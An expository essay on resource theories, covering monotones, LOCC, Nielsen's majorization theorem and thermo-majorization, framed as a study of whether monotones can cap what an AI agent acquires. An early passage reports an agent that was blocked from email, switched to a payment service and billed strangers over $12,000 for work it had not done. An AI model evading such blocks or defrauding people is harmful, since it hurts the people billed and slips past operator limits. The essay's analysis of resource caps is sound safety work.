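# Resource theories as formal models of convertibility, and whether their monotones can cap what an AI agent acquires

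## What a resource theory is and why a cap on one resource can fail

A resource theory is a mathematical account of what an agent can turn into what, when it can use some operations freely and others not at all. Physicists built most of the examples, first for heat and later for correlations between quantum particles, but the same definitions apply to chemicals, groceries or money. The field's main tool is the monotone, which assigns a number to each thing the agent might hold, such that no free operation can increase that number.

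Monotones are relevant to the practical problem of limiting what AI agents acquire. These agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and act on their own. Suppose an operator gives an agent $1,000 and forbids it to hold more. The agent can rent computing time, buy data, or pay somebody for a favour. Its balance only goes down, so it never breaks the rule while acquiring things the rule does not count. Fixed prices would at least limit each purchase, since $1,000 buys only so many processor-hours at a given rate. But prices fall, people give things away, and a purchase may bring in more money.

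Operators already run agents on roughly these terms. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a trial in which the research group Andon Labs gave three leading models $1,000 for each of 15 businesses, along with a debit card, web hosting and the ability to start sub-agents. All 15 businesses lost money, so it was evidently much easier to turn dollars into other things than to turn those things back into dollars. Agents can already spend money productively, however. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) reports on FrontierML, a benchmark that gives an agent $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and on computing power for training models. The stronger agents reliably produced better models when they had more to spend.

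A limit on cash can also miss a cost. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents received $300 each, or $2,100 in all, and earned nothing. Running the models cost about $2,800, which the allowances could not have covered. One agent sent so much email that its providers blocked it. It then switched to sending invoices through a payment service and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

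Engineers usually respond by setting several limits at once. Docker's *Budget* documentation page for running agents describes separate limits on money, tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and working time, each of which is unlimited if the operator leaves it unset. Three limits are better than one, but none covers stored data, accounts or favours. The total matters because, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out, an agent with more compute can run larger swarms with more reasoning steps and more memory, and whoever controls its resources has leverage over what it can achieve.

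### The basic terms

From here on, a resource is anything whose possession someone tracks, whether a physical state, a process, a stock of goods, or a bundle of these. *A mathematical theory of resources* (Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens, 2014) gives a simple example in which the only goods are apples and bananas, so a resource is a pair (*a*, *b*), meaning *a* apples and *b* bananas.

A free operation is one that the agent may use as often as it wants and in any combination. In the fruit example, the only free operation is eating. A free operation can still use up resources, as eating uses up fruit and renting a processor uses up dollars. Both count as free because they use only resources that are already accounted for.

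The notation x ⪰ y means that some sequence of free operations converts x into y. Eating converts (2, 3) into (1, 0), so (2, 3) ⪰ (1, 0), but no free operations convert (1, 0) back into (2, 3). This relation is called the convertibility preorder. It is a preorder because doing nothing converts every resource into itself, and if x converts into y and y into z, then x converts into z. Some pairs convert in neither direction, such as three apples and three bananas. A free state is a resource that free operations can produce from any resource, so it has no value in the theory. In this example, the free state is the empty bowl, (0, 0).

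A monotone is a function M from resources to numbers such that x ⪰ y implies M(x) ≥ M(y). The number of apples, the number of bananas, and the total price of the fruit at any fixed non-negative prices are all monotones. If M(x) is less than M(y), no sequence of free operations converts x to y. But a single monotone with M(x) ≥ M(y) doesn't guarantee that the conversion is possible. For example, three apples have a higher apple count than three bananas, but they can't be converted into three bananas.

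Chemistry makes a less trivial case, because its operations create things that were not there before. Fritz (2015), in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids*, takes collections of molecules as the resources and whatever reactions the available equipment can carry out as the free operations. One such reaction is

2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O.

The reaction starts with no water and ends with two molecules of it, so the amount of water is not a monotone. There are four hydrogen atoms and two oxygen atoms both before and after, and no chemical reaction changes either count. Fritz calls this kind of monotone a conservation law. Both M and −M are monotones, so the value can go neither up nor down. Atom counts have the same limitation as in the fruit example. They are equal for water and for the two gases, so they cannot show whether the chemist has the apparatus to split the water again.

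### What makes a cap conversion-proof

Suppose a safety officer wants no more than one molecule of water in a vessel. A rule that limits only water would allow two molecules of hydrogen and one of oxygen, which a spark can turn into two molecules of water. A rule that allows at most two hydrogen atoms prevents this, because every water molecule needs two of them. Reactions cannot increase the number of hydrogen atoms, so limiting them also limits the water that can form.

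In general, a cap requires some quantity Q to stay at or below a level c. The cap is conversion-proof if, for every resource x that satisfies it and every y with x ⪰ y, the resource y satisfies it too. When Q is a monotone this follows at once, since Q(y) ≤ Q(x) ≤ c, and the length of the sequence of conversions makes no difference. When Q is not a monotone, there is some conversion from x to y with Q(y) > Q(x), and a cap set at c = Q(x) fails for an agent that starts with x. The quantities that one can cap safely at every level are therefore exactly the monotones. (A quantity that is not a monotone may survive at one particular level, if all of its rises happen to stop short of that level.)

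Adding an operation can stop a quantity from being a monotone. Suppose a stall next to the fruit bowl gives two bananas for an apple. An agent that starts with five apples and no bananas is within a limit of five bananas, but it can now finish with ten. The banana count is no longer a monotone, but 2a + b, where a is the number of apples and b the number of bananas, still is, because a swap leaves it unchanged and eating lowers it. A cap of ten on 2a + b holds whatever the agent does with the bowl and the stall, but not if a passer-by donates a crate of bananas. A cap of this sort on an AI agent therefore needs both a complete list of the agent's conversions and some control over what comes in from outside.

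### Entangled pairs and distant laboratories

Most of what researchers know about monotones comes from quantum physics, especially the theory of entanglement.

A quantum state is a description of a system from which one can calculate the probability of each result of any measurement. The simplest system, a qubit, has two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, and can also be in a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Someone who measures it then finds 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Two qubits held together have a single joint state. Often this is just a state of the first alongside a state of the second, but consider

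(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

If this were a product of a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and c|0⟩ + d|1⟩, the missing |01⟩ term would require ad = 0, and then either the |00⟩ term or the |11⟩ term would vanish. So the pair has a definite joint state although neither qubit has one of its own. The pair is entangled, and maximally so. Measuring both qubits always gives matching results. Matching cards in two sealed envelopes would agree too, but the entangled pair also agrees under a second, incompatible kind of measurement, where a random mixture of |00⟩ and |11⟩ would agree only half the time. Physicists often consider many copies of such a state at once, because a conversion that fails for a single copy sometimes succeeds with many.

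Alice now has one qubit of each pair in her laboratory, and Bob has the other in his, some distance away. Each can do anything quantum mechanics allows in their own laboratory, and they can talk by telephone, but they cannot send each other quantum particles. The operations this allows are called local operations and classical communication, or LOCC. The restriction has a practical basis. Plenio and Virmani's *An introduction to entanglement measures* explains that noise damages quantum states sent over long distances, whereas ordinary telecommunications are close to perfect.

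LOCC cannot create entanglement. Suppose Alice and Bob start with unrelated systems. Alice measures or prepares something, gets outcome i with probability pᵢ, and tells Bob, who acts accordingly. They then share a random mixture, with probabilities pᵢ, of cases in which Alice has one state and Bob has another. Further rounds of actions and messages give mixtures of the same form, which physicists call separable states. LOCC can also produce any separable state, since Alice can draw i at random and tell Bob the result, and each can then prepare the corresponding state. The separable states are therefore the free states of LOCC, and all other states are entangled.

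Entanglement that already exists cannot grow either, though here there is a qualification that matters for caps. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, in *Concentrating Partial Entanglement by Local Operations*, published in 1996, measured the entanglement of a pair cos θ|00⟩ + sin θ|11⟩ by

E = −cos²θ log₂(cos²θ) − sin²θ log₂(sin²θ),

which is the entropy, or uncertainty, of either particle taken alone. It runs from 0 for an unentangled pair to 1 for a maximally entangled one, and that maximum defines a unit, the ebit. Nothing Alice does can change the overall statistics of Bob's particle, or she could signal to him faster than light. Her measurement only sorts those statistics into cases, and the average entropy of the cases cannot exceed the entropy of the whole. So the expected value of E never rises. A particular outcome, however, can leave the pair with more entanglement than it began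 with, and Bennett and colleagues describe Alice and Bob as able to gamble with what they have. A cap on E would hold on average over many attempts and could fail in a lucky one.

Entanglement can also be converted into quantum communication. In quantum teleportation, Alice and Bob use up one ebit and a two-bit telephone message to achieve the same effect as Alice sending Bob one qubit. A ban on sending qubits therefore does little if they have a stock of entangled pairs. Limiting the stock works better, because k ebits can replace at most k qubit transmissions. Each transmission can create one ebit, so if k ebits could replace more than k transmissions, Alice and Bob could end up with more than k ebits, which LOCC forbids.

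### From heat engines to a general theory

Questions about convertibility are older than the vocabulary of resource theories. In the 1820s, Carnot asked how much work a heat engine could extract from two bodies at different temperatures. Physicists eventually answered this question using a single quantity, entropy.

Schrödinger named entanglement in the 1930s, but for decades physicists regarded it mainly as an oddity of quantum theory. In the mid-1990s, researchers in quantum information began to treat it as a resource that could be stored and used up. *Catalysis in Quantum Information Theory* (2023) traces the idea of a resource theory to papers from 1996 and 1997 by groups around Bennett and Vedral. Teleportation had shown a few years earlier that an entangled pair could be used to transfer a quantum state.

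Researchers then built other resource theories on the same pattern. In the theory of asymmetry, which grew out of work on quantum reference frames by Gour and Spekkens in 2008, the resources are states that break a symmetry, such as a gyroscope that singles out a direction in space. In the theory of athermality, the free states are those in equilibrium with surroundings at a fixed temperature, so a cup of coffee is a resource only while it is hotter or colder than the room. Baumgratz, Cramer and Plenio developed a resource theory of coherence, the presence of superposition, in 2014. In *Quantum Resource Theories* (2018), Chitambar and Gour review more than a dozen such theories and find that many of the same mathematical tools work across them.

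By then Coecke and colleagues had written down what the theories had in common. Their definition, stated in category theory, includes nothing specific to quantum mechanics or even to physics. It requires only that one can combine resources and carry out conversions in sequence or in parallel.

They also distinguish two traditions in science. The dynamicist tradition describes how systems behave when nobody interferes, regardless of what anyone knows about them. The pragmatic tradition describes how far an agent can know and control a system. An astronomer predicting an orbit works in the dynamicist tradition, while Carnot worked in the pragmatic one. Resource theories are pragmatic because what counts as free depends on the agent's abilities, so two agents with different equipment face different preorders over the same objects.

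A monotone is only as reliable as the restriction it depends on. The hydrogen count holds for any chemist, however well equipped, because it rests on a law of nature, and it fails only for someone who can carry out nuclear reactions. The rule that entanglement cannot grow depends partly on there being no usable quantum link between two buildings. Plenio and Virmani note that the meaning of "more entangled" would probably change under a weaker or stronger restriction. If an engineer lays a fibre that carries qubits intact from Alice to Bob, and they can use it freely, entangled pairs become free states and a limit on ebits has no effect.

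## Choosing the resources and the free operations

Whoever sets a cap must therefore decide what to count as a resource and which operations to treat as free before any monotone can be useful. The general definition of a resource theory makes these decisions precise. It also rules out some choices, because certain collections of operations look harmless but cannot serve as free operations.

### Objects, arrows and two ways of combining them

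Coecke and colleagues define a resource theory as a symmetric monoidal category, a technical term whose parts each stand for something simple.

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. The objects here are resources, and an arrow f: A → B is one way of turning A into B using only free operations. If f turns A into B and g turns B into C, then f followed by g is an arrow from A to C. Each object has an identity arrow, which stands for doing nothing to it. The Haber process, for example, makes ammonia, N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃, through a sequence of reactions. The whole sequence is one arrow, and a different sequence from the same reactants to the same product is another arrow.

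"Monoidal" means that resources and conversions can also be combined side by side. Any two resources A and B have a combination A ⊗ B, such as potato ⊗ carrot. If f turns A into B and g turns C into D, then f ⊗ g does both, turning A ⊗ C into B ⊗ D. A void resource, I, represents having nothing, so adding it to another resource makes no difference. "Symmetric" means that order doesn't matter, so carrot ⊗ potato is equivalent to potato ⊗ carrot.

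The definition also covers less tangible resources, such as randomness. Here the objects are random sources and the arrows are fixed rules for relabelling their outcomes. For example, calling even numbers heads and odd numbers tails converts a fair die into a fair coin. Any three faces can count as heads, so there are 20 arrows from the die to the coin. No arrow goes from the coin to the die, because a fixed rule applied to two outcomes cannot yield six. Two dice thrown independently are die ⊗ die, a source with 36 equally likely outcomes.

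Under this definition, a resource is free if an arrow leads to it from the void resource. This matches the earlier description of a free state as something an agent can produce from anything, provided the agent can discard what it has and start from nothing. Coecke and colleagues do not assume free disposal, since some resources, such as nuclear waste, are expensive to get rid of. Assuming it can also make a theory trivial. *Additive monotones for resource theories of parallel-combinable processes with discarding* (Fong and Nava-Kopp, 2015) gives an example in which the resources are noisy communication channels. If an agent puts a channel beside a process that has no possible input, the pair has no possible input either, so it is mathematically the same object whichever channel the agent used. If disposal is free, the agent can then discard that process and keep a different channel from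 the one it put in. Every channel therefore converts into every other, so the theory cannot rank them.

### Marking some processes as free

People usually build a resource theory from a process theory instead of specifying it arrow by arrow. A process theory is also a symmetric monoidal category, but its objects are types of system, such as a qubit, and its arrows are all the things anyone could do to those systems, with no limit on the resources used. The next step is to choose which processes are free. Coecke and colleagues require the free processes to include doing nothing to any given system, as well as every sequential or side-by-side combination of free processes.

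This yields a theory of states. A state is a process with no input, a way of preparing a system. A state s converts into a state t if some free process ξ turns s into t. The theory of randomness is one example. Its processes are all the ways of responding to an input, including random ones, and its free processes are those that involve no chance. Its states are probability distributions, and its free states are the distributions with only one possible outcome, such as a die that always shows four.

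It also yields a theory in which the processes themselves are resources. Suppose an agent has a device that carries out a process f. It can prepare the input with a free process ξ₁, run the device, and treat the output with another free process ξ₂. It can also keep a side system Z that bypasses the device. The device converts into one that carries out g if

ξ₂ ∘ (f ⊗ 1_Z) ∘ ξ₁ = g,

where ∘ means "after" and 1_Z means doing nothing to Z. Coecke and colleagues show that any circuit that uses f once, and otherwise only free processes, fits this pattern. In telecommunications f might be a noisy line, with an encoder before it and a decoder after it. The resulting g is a line that carries fewer distinct messages but garbles them less often.

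Two devices are worth more to an agent that can choose when to use each. *Entanglement of a bipartite channel* considers the case where Alice and Bob share entanglement but have no classical communication channel.

In that 2019 paper, two noiseless quantum channels, one in each direction, are more useful to Alice and Bob than a single device that sends both ways simultaneously. With separate channels, Bob can read what Alice sent before he replies. Coecke and colleagues therefore have one construction for devices an agent must run side by side and another for devices it can use in any order. A cap on an agent that chooses its own timing needs the second, more permissive construction.

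### What remains when only convertibility matters

A conversion-proof cap has to hold whichever method the agent uses, so for most purposes it is enough to know whether a method exists. Keep only the relation x ⪰ y, which now means that there is at least one arrow from x to y, and forget the arrows themselves. Write + for combination and 0 for the void resource. The result is an ordered commutative monoid. "Commutative monoid" means that + behaves like ordinary addition, in that order and grouping make no difference and adding 0 has no effect. The order must also respect combination:

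if a ⪰ b and c ⪰ d, then a + c ⪰ b + d.

Fong and Nava-Kopp prove that every resource theory gives such a structure. Identity arrows and composing arrows in sequence make ⪰ a preorder, and combining arrows side by side gives the rule above.

The 20 ways of turning a die into a coin are now reduced to the single fact that die ⪰ coin. Resources that convert into each other also become indistinguishable, and *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* treats them as the same resource. This is harmless for convertibility, but converting a resource and then converting it back need not be the same as doing nothing. Alice and Bob can convert any unentangled state into any other by throwing the first away and preparing the second. If they convert it back in the same way, they get a state of the original kind, but without any correlations the original had with a third system.

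Monotones depend only on the order, so they cannot measure anything this step discards. For example, if it matters how long a conversion takes, time has to be one of the resources.

The order does not determine how resources combine, either. Coecke and colleagues compare the apples and bananas from before with a theory of proficiency, in which a pair (*a*, *b*) gives a person's levels in arithmetic and biology, and the only free operation is forgetting. In both theories (*a*, *b*) converts into (*a*′, *b*′) exactly when *a* ≥ *a*′ and *b* ≥ *b*′, so the orders are identical. But amounts of fruit add, while a group's level in a subject is that of its best member. Combining (3, 1) with (2, 4) gives (5, 5) in fruit and (3, 4) in proficiency.

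Whether a resource adds up when agents pool it affects how one enforces a cap. Two agents who each keep to a limit of five apples can have ten between them, whereas two agents who each keep to level five in arithmetic are still at level five as a pair. Checking agents one at a time is therefore enough for a cap on arithmetic level but not for a cap on apples.

### From below and from above

*Quantum Coherence as a Resource* (2016) describes two ways to choose a set of free operations. To choose from below, one starts with the constraints on the agent, works out what it can do, and then sees which states it can produce. The standard example is LOCC, which consists of all local operations, all classical messages, and all combinations of them. To choose from above, one starts with the free states and allows every operation that turns free states only into free states. The requirement that free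 operations never create a resource from free states is so common that physicists call it the golden rule. *Functional analytic insights into irreversibility of quantum resources* (2022) uses it as an axiom to define the largest possible class of free operations.

The two routes can give very different answers. Suppose Alice holds a qubit A, Bob holds a qubit B, and a machine swaps them. If the qubits were unentangled before, they are unentangled afterwards, since their states have only changed places. The swap therefore satisfies the golden rule, and anyone choosing from above would count it as free.

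It is nevertheless a long way from LOCC. Collins, Linden and Popescu (2000), in *The non-local content of quantum operations*, have Alice prepare an entangled pair, A and a, entirely inside her own laboratory, while Bob prepares B and b in his. Leaving out a constant factor, the state is

(|0⟩_A|0⟩_a + |1⟩_A|1⟩_a)(|0⟩_B|0⟩_b + |1⟩_B|1⟩_b).

There is no entanglement between the laboratories, so this is a free state. The machine then swaps A and B. The qubit Alice kept is now entangled with one in Bob's laboratory, and the qubit Bob kept is entangled with one in hers, so they share two ebits. Since LOCC cannot create entanglement, performing the swap by LOCC must use up at least two ebits, and no operation on two qubits needs more.

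The golden rule missed this because it tested the machine only on A and B. *Nuclear-electronic spin systems, magnetic resonance, and quantum information processing* (2013) draws the same distinction and adds that if a continuous interaction performs the swap, it must entangle the two qubits at some moment. A machine that stopped early could therefore break the golden rule even without the extra partners.

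The operations that satisfy the golden rule are thus not a legitimate free part in the sense of Coecke and colleagues. Doing nothing to a and b is allowed, and so is swapping A and B, but doing both side by side is not. The swap is also not covered by the word "symmetric" in the definition, which refers to changing the order of whole systems. In entanglement theory every system has a part for Alice and a part for Bob, and reordering the systems leaves each part in its own laboratory.

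Chitambar and Gour describe the natural fix, which is to require that an operation create no resource even when it acts on one part of a larger system. This requirement excludes the swap. In entanglement theory, it leaves the separable operations, which are still a larger class than LOCC but approximate it much more closely.

Even the stricter test can admit operations that nobody can build from the list. Heimendahl, Heinrich and Gross (2020), in *The axiomatic and the operational approaches to resource theories of magic*, studied stabiliser operations, which are central to designs for error-corrected quantum computers. The list consists of certain reversible operations called Clifford gates, certain measurements, and ordinary classical control. A classical computer can simulate all of these efficiently, and the states they produce are called stabiliser states. The stricter test admits every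 operation that preserves mixtures of stabiliser states, including when it acts on part of a larger system. Heimendahl and colleagues settled an open problem by showing that this class is larger than the class of operations built from the list.

In thermodynamics, Gibbs-preserving operations leave a system in thermal equilibrium if it was there already. All of them count as free when free operations are defined from above. *Gibbs-preserving operations requiring infinite amount of quantum coherence* (2024) shows that some of them would take an unlimited supply of coherence to carry out with realistic thermal operations.

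Choosing the free operations from above can put a cap's errors on the safe side, because if no operation in a large class can raise a quantity, then no operation in a smaller class inside it can either. Chitambar and Gour make the corresponding point about impossibility proofs, and note that larger classes are often much easier to analyse. LOCC is notoriously awkward to work with. *General Quantum Resource Theories* (2020) gives one reason, which is that LOCC is not a compact set, because a series of LOCC procedures can come ever closer to an operation that is not itself LOCC.

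But this safety depends on the larger class containing everything the agent can do, which the golden rule does not establish. The rule excludes any operation that creates the resource from the free class, but an agent that has such an operation can still use it. A larger class also leaves fewer monotones to choose from, and may simplify the theory less than hoped. For example, even when all non-entangling operations are free, some bulk conversions of entanglement are irreversible.

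Choosing from below, by contrast, makes every free operation one that the agent can perform, so the order describes its real options as long as the list is complete. If the list is too short, the theory will have monotones that the agent can raise. Chitambar and Gour describe an extreme case for coherence, in which the only free operations are those built from free components and almost no resource converts into any other. A cap would look easy to set in such a theory, mainly because the theory leaves out most of what an experimenter might do.

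Using both approaches seems sensible for a cap, first compiling the list from below and then looking for a more tractable class that provably contains it and still allows side-by-side use.

The free states do not determine the free operations. Gonda (2021), in *Resource Theories as Quantale Modules*, compares LOCC with a theory in which Alice and Bob share random numbers in advance but cannot communicate. Separable states are free in both, but the two theories order entangled states differently because classical communication makes some conversions possible that shared random numbers do not. Gonda recommends LOCC for a future quantum internet, where classical communication would be available, and the other theory for experiments that forbid communication between the two sides.

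Even choosing the free states can take judgement. *Quantum Qomrades* (2025) examines two restricted versions of thermodynamics in which no state would be free under the conventional definition. It instead declares the equilibrium states free, on the grounds that this makes better physical sense.

Diaz, Mele and colleagues (2025), in *A unified approach to quantum resource theories*, say that choices based on experimental constraints "can sometimes seem arbitrary". They propose selecting a mathematical structure and counting every operation that preserves it as free. For entanglement, the structure is the set of quantities that Alice and Bob can each measure locally. If their systems are the same size, swapping the systems also preserves this structure, because it only exchanges her quantities with his. The approach is more uniform than a list of laboratory procedures, but someone still has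 to decide whether to count the swap as free.

### How permitted steps add up to a forbidden one

Free operations can be combined any number of times, so a list of them can allow far more than any single entry suggests. *General Quantum Resource Theories* therefore rejects operations that create even a negligible amount of a resource, because two of them in a row may exceed the threshold that each respects alone.

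Adding a single entry to the list of free operations can be just as damaging. In the theory of nonuniformity, an agent may apply any reversible quantum operation, discard any system, and prepare completely mixed states, in which every outcome of every measurement on a qubit is equally likely. Coecke and colleagues report that if any other state is also free, the agent can approximate every quantum process for free. Roughly, this is because reversible operations can concentrate the order in many copies of a slightly non-random state into a few nearly pure qubits. With a supply of pure qubits, the agent can carry out any quantum process using only reversible operations and disposal. This collapse is hard to foresee from the list, and for some kinds of operation no algorithm can determine in general what a list generates.

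Teleportation, which gets round a ban on sending qubits, is the best-known composite of this sort. Alice and Bob share the pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and Alice has a further qubit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, which she may not know. She measures jointly which of four maximally entangled states her two qubits are in. The four results are equally likely, and they leave Bob's qubit in one of the states

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, α|0⟩ − β|1⟩, α|1⟩ + β|0⟩, α|1⟩ − β|0⟩.

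Alice telephones the two-bit result to Bob. Depending on the result, Bob reverses the sign, exchanges 0 and 1, does both, or does neither, and then has the original state. The local measurement, telephone call and local adjustment are all permitted, and an inspector checking them one at a time would find none that moves a quantum state between the laboratories.

Collins and colleagues extend the method to every other forbidden operation on two qubits. Alice teleports her qubit to Bob, who performs the operation in his own laboratory and teleports her qubit back. Two ebits in total and two bits of classical communication in each direction are enough for any two-qubit operation, including the swap.

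Entangled pairs can substitute for a quantum channel, but a theory of states alone cannot represent this conversion because a channel is a process. The theory must include both states and processes. Such substitutes will be harder to find for an AI agent, because nobody has fully listed its available actions.

Another mistake is to assume that a state that is worthless in one theory is also worthless in another. In *Analyzing the free states of one quantum resource theory as resource states*, Deneris, Braccia and colleagues (2025) scored the free states of eight theories by the standards of the others. Each score is 1 for a free state and falls as the state becomes more resourceful. Fermionic Gaussian states, for example, are free in a theory whose operations a classical computer can simulate efficiently. But the average entanglement score of random fermionic Gaussian states on *n* qubits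 is 1/(2*n* − 1), which is 1/15 for eight qubits and approaches zero, the most entangled value, as *n* grows.

They also drew 200 random free states from each theory and 200 random states from all those possible, then compared them in pairs. Stabiliser states were the most entangled family. For eight qubits, they scored as less entangled in only 6.4% of their comparisons, against 28.7% for the states drawn from all those possible. Limiting only magic, physicists' term for the resource that stabiliser states lack, would place no effective limit on entanglement.

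Some pairs of theories conflict less sharply. Product states, in which no qubit is entangled with any other, come very close to being fermionic Gaussian states when there are many qubits. Their average score for magic tends towards the most resourceful value, but for eight qubits they still contained less magic than the states they were compared with in about 81% of comparisons. Deneris and colleagues regard the general pattern as expected, since the free states of any one theory are a vanishing fraction of all states on a large system.

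The disagreements become dangerous when an agent has the free operations of two theories at once. Magic states are states that stabiliser operations cannot produce. A standard example is a set of unentangled qubits, which are free in entanglement theory. Clifford gates are free in the theory of magic, although they can create entanglement. An operator who consulted each theory separately might allow both. But Heimendahl and colleagues note that stabiliser operations with a supply of magic states are enough for universal quantum computation, so the agent could run any quantum computation. The operator therefore needs a single list of free operations for each agent, however many resources the operator wants to limit.

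## Testing whether one resource can be converted into another

The free operations determine which conversions are possible, but checking a particular pair of resources can be hard. An LOCC procedure may have any number of rounds, so failing to find one that works doesn't show that the conversion is impossible. Some theories have an exact test, a calculation whose answer is yes exactly when a conversion exists. The best understood of these tests is majorization, which compares two lists of probabilities.

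### Majorization and Nielsen's theorem

A state is pure if it is not a random mixture of other states. By choosing suitable basis states in each laboratory, Alice and Bob can write any pure state of two systems as

√λ₁|11⟩ + √λ₂|22⟩ + … + √λ_d|dd⟩,

where the λs are probabilities that add up to 1. If both of them measure in these bases, they both find i with probability λᵢ. Each can change basis reversibly without the other's help, so two states with the same list of λs convert into each other, and only the list matters for convertibility. An unentangled pair has the list (1, 0, …, 0). A maximally entangled pair has the list (1/d, …, 1/d).

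A list q majorizes a list p if, for every k, the k largest entries of q add up to at least as much as the k largest entries of p. Roughly, this means q is more uneven than p. For example, (0.8, 0.2) majorizes (0.5, 0.5).

Nielsen proved in *Conditions for a class of entanglement transformations* that LOCC can convert a pure state with list p into one with list q, with certainty, exactly when q majorizes p. Evenness is the valuable property in this theory, so the less entangled state has the larger partial sums. The perfectly even list converts into every other list of the same length, and every list converts into (1, 0, …, 0).

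LOCC can make a list less even. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pair with the list (0.5, 0.5) and want (0.8, 0.2). Alice makes a measurement that reveals only a little about her qubit. One outcome shifts the weights of |00⟩ and |11⟩ to 0.8 and 0.2, and the other shifts them to 0.2 and 0.8. She tells Bob which outcome she got, and if it was the second, they each swap 0 and 1, so they end up with the same state either way. If the original list is uneven, they first rotate their qubits so that the two outcomes are again equivalent.

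Longer lists reduce to this case. If q majorizes p, then q can be turned into p in at most d − 1 steps, each partly averaging two entries. Alice and Bob start from p and undo the averaging one step at a time. Each step takes one measurement and a one-bit message, so d − 1 bits of communication are enough.

To show that no other conversions are possible, Nielsen uses Lo and Popescu's result that a single measurement by Alice, a message to Bob and an action by Bob can replace any LOCC procedure for converting one pure state into another. If every outcome of Alice's measurement leads to the target, the initial state of her system, taken alone, must be a random mixture of rotated copies of its final state. Mixing can't make the list less even, because the sum of the k largest entries after mixing is never more than the average of that sum over the states being mixed. The initial list is therefore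 at least as even as the final one.

### A pair that converts in neither direction

Jonathan and Plenio, in *Entanglement-assisted local manipulation of pure quantum states*, consider the lists

p = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0).

Their partial sums are as follows.

| | Largest entry | Two largest | Three largest | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| q | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

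Converting p into q requires every number in the second row to be at least as large as the one above it. This fails for the sum of the two largest entries, where 0.75 is less than 0.8. Converting q into p requires every number in the second row to be no larger than the one above it, which fails for the largest entry and for the sum of the three largest. The two states are therefore incomparable, meaning neither can be converted into the other.

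Entropy gives a different impression. For a list of any length, the entropy of entanglement is −Σλᵢ log₂λᵢ, which comes to about 1.72 ebits for p and 1.5 for q. Since entropy is a monotone, this correctly rules out converting q into p. But anyone who treated falling entropy as permission would conclude that p converts into q, and it does not. (Entropy does much better as a guide when Alice and Bob convert many copies at once.)

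In *Entanglement of pure states for a single copy*, Vidal replaces the single number with several. Let T_k be the sum of all entries from the k-th largest onwards.

| | T₂ | T₃ | T₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| q | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

These tail sums are 1 minus the partial sums, so by Nielsen's theorem one pure state can be converted into another exactly when no tail sum would have to rise. The tail sums are therefore a complete set of monotones for pure states of two systems. They also show why p can't be converted into q. The state p has more than enough entanglement by the first and third measures, but it has only 20% of its weight outside its two largest terms, and q needs 25%.

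The tail sums also give the highest probability of success when a conversion can't be guaranteed. LOCC cannot raise T₃ on average. If Alice and Bob obtain q from p with probability P, the average of T₃ afterwards is at least 0.25P, which cannot exceed the initial value of 0.2. So P is at most 0.2/0.25, or 80%. Vidal proved that the best possible probability is the smallest ratio of a tail sum of p to the corresponding tail sum of q, and gave a procedure that achieves it.

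In this case, Alice and Bob first convert p into a state with the list (0.533, 0.267, 0.2, 0), which they can do with certainty. Alice then performs a measurement that, four times out of five, reduces the two largest weights by a quarter relative to the third, leaving q. Otherwise they are left with (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0), which they cannot convert into q because it has no third term. Converting q into p has zero probability of success, because q has only three terms and LOCC cannot add a fourth.

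This assumes that Alice and Bob have no other resources. If they can borrow a suitable entangled pair and return it unchanged, they can convert p into q with certainty.

### Exact tests in other theories

In the theory of nonuniformity, whose free operations add randomness, the test is reversed. A state converts into another of the same size exactly when the first state's list majorizes the second's (Gour, Müller and colleagues, 2013, *The resource theory of informational nonequilibrium in thermodynamics*). For example, exchanging the two levels of a system with probability ¼ turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.7, 0.3), and no free operation can undo this. Reversing the test swaps the states a given state can become with those it can come from, but incomparable pairs stay incomparable (de Oliveira Junior, Czartowski and colleagues, 2022, *Geometric structure of thermal cones*). So neither p nor q converts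 into the other here either.

The partial sums can be drawn as a curve that starts at the origin. Each entry, from largest to smallest, adds a straight segment that goes right by 1/d and up by the entry's value. One list majorizes another if its curve is nowhere below the other's, and two lists are incomparable if their curves cross.

The curves can also compare systems of different sizes. Gour and colleagues show that adding a completely mixed qubit to (0.9, 0.1) gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05), which has the same curve, as expected because completely mixed qubits are free. A pure state of a three-level system, (1, 0, 0), has a steeper curve than a pure state of a two-level system, (1, 0), and is a stronger resource. In entanglement theory, the extra zero would make no difference because LOCC can prepare unentangled pure states for free.

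A heat bath requires a further change, because at equilibrium a system is more likely to be in a low-energy level than in a high one. Horodecki and Oppenheim (2011), in *Fundamental limitations for quantum and nanoscale thermodynamics*, call the resulting test thermo-majorization. We sort the levels by the ratio of their probability to their equilibrium probability, largest first. We then draw the curve as before, except that each step goes right by the level's equilibrium probability instead of 1/d. A state converts into another exactly when its curve is nowhere below the other's. If all levels have the same energy, every step has the same width and the test is ordinary majorization. Thermo-majorization applies to states with no superposition of different energies; superpositions in the target state need a more complicated treatment.

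An atom has two levels whose energies differ by kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the bath. At equilibrium, it is in the lower level with probability 2/3 and the upper level with probability 1/3. An experimenter starts with the atom certainly in the lower level and wants it to be in the upper level with probability 0.6. The textbook criterion is that free energy, which is average energy minus temperature times entropy, must fall. Here it falls from 0 to about −0.26kT.

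The curves cross nevertheless. One-third of the way along, the initial state's curve is at 0.5 and the target's is at 0.6, but two-thirds of the way along they are at 1 and 0.8. The physical reason is that free operations must leave an atom at equilibrium unchanged, and such an atom is in the lower level twice as often as in the upper one. An operation must therefore be half as likely to move an atom up from the lower level as to move one down from the upper level, so it can move an atom up at most half the time.

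Horodecki and Oppenheim's method also gives the work needed to make the conversion possible. Supplying work W compresses the initial curve horizontally by a factor of e^(−W/kT), which makes it steep enough once W reaches kT ln 1.2, or about 0.18kT. The change therefore requires work, although free energy alone would suggest that it could yield 0.26kT.

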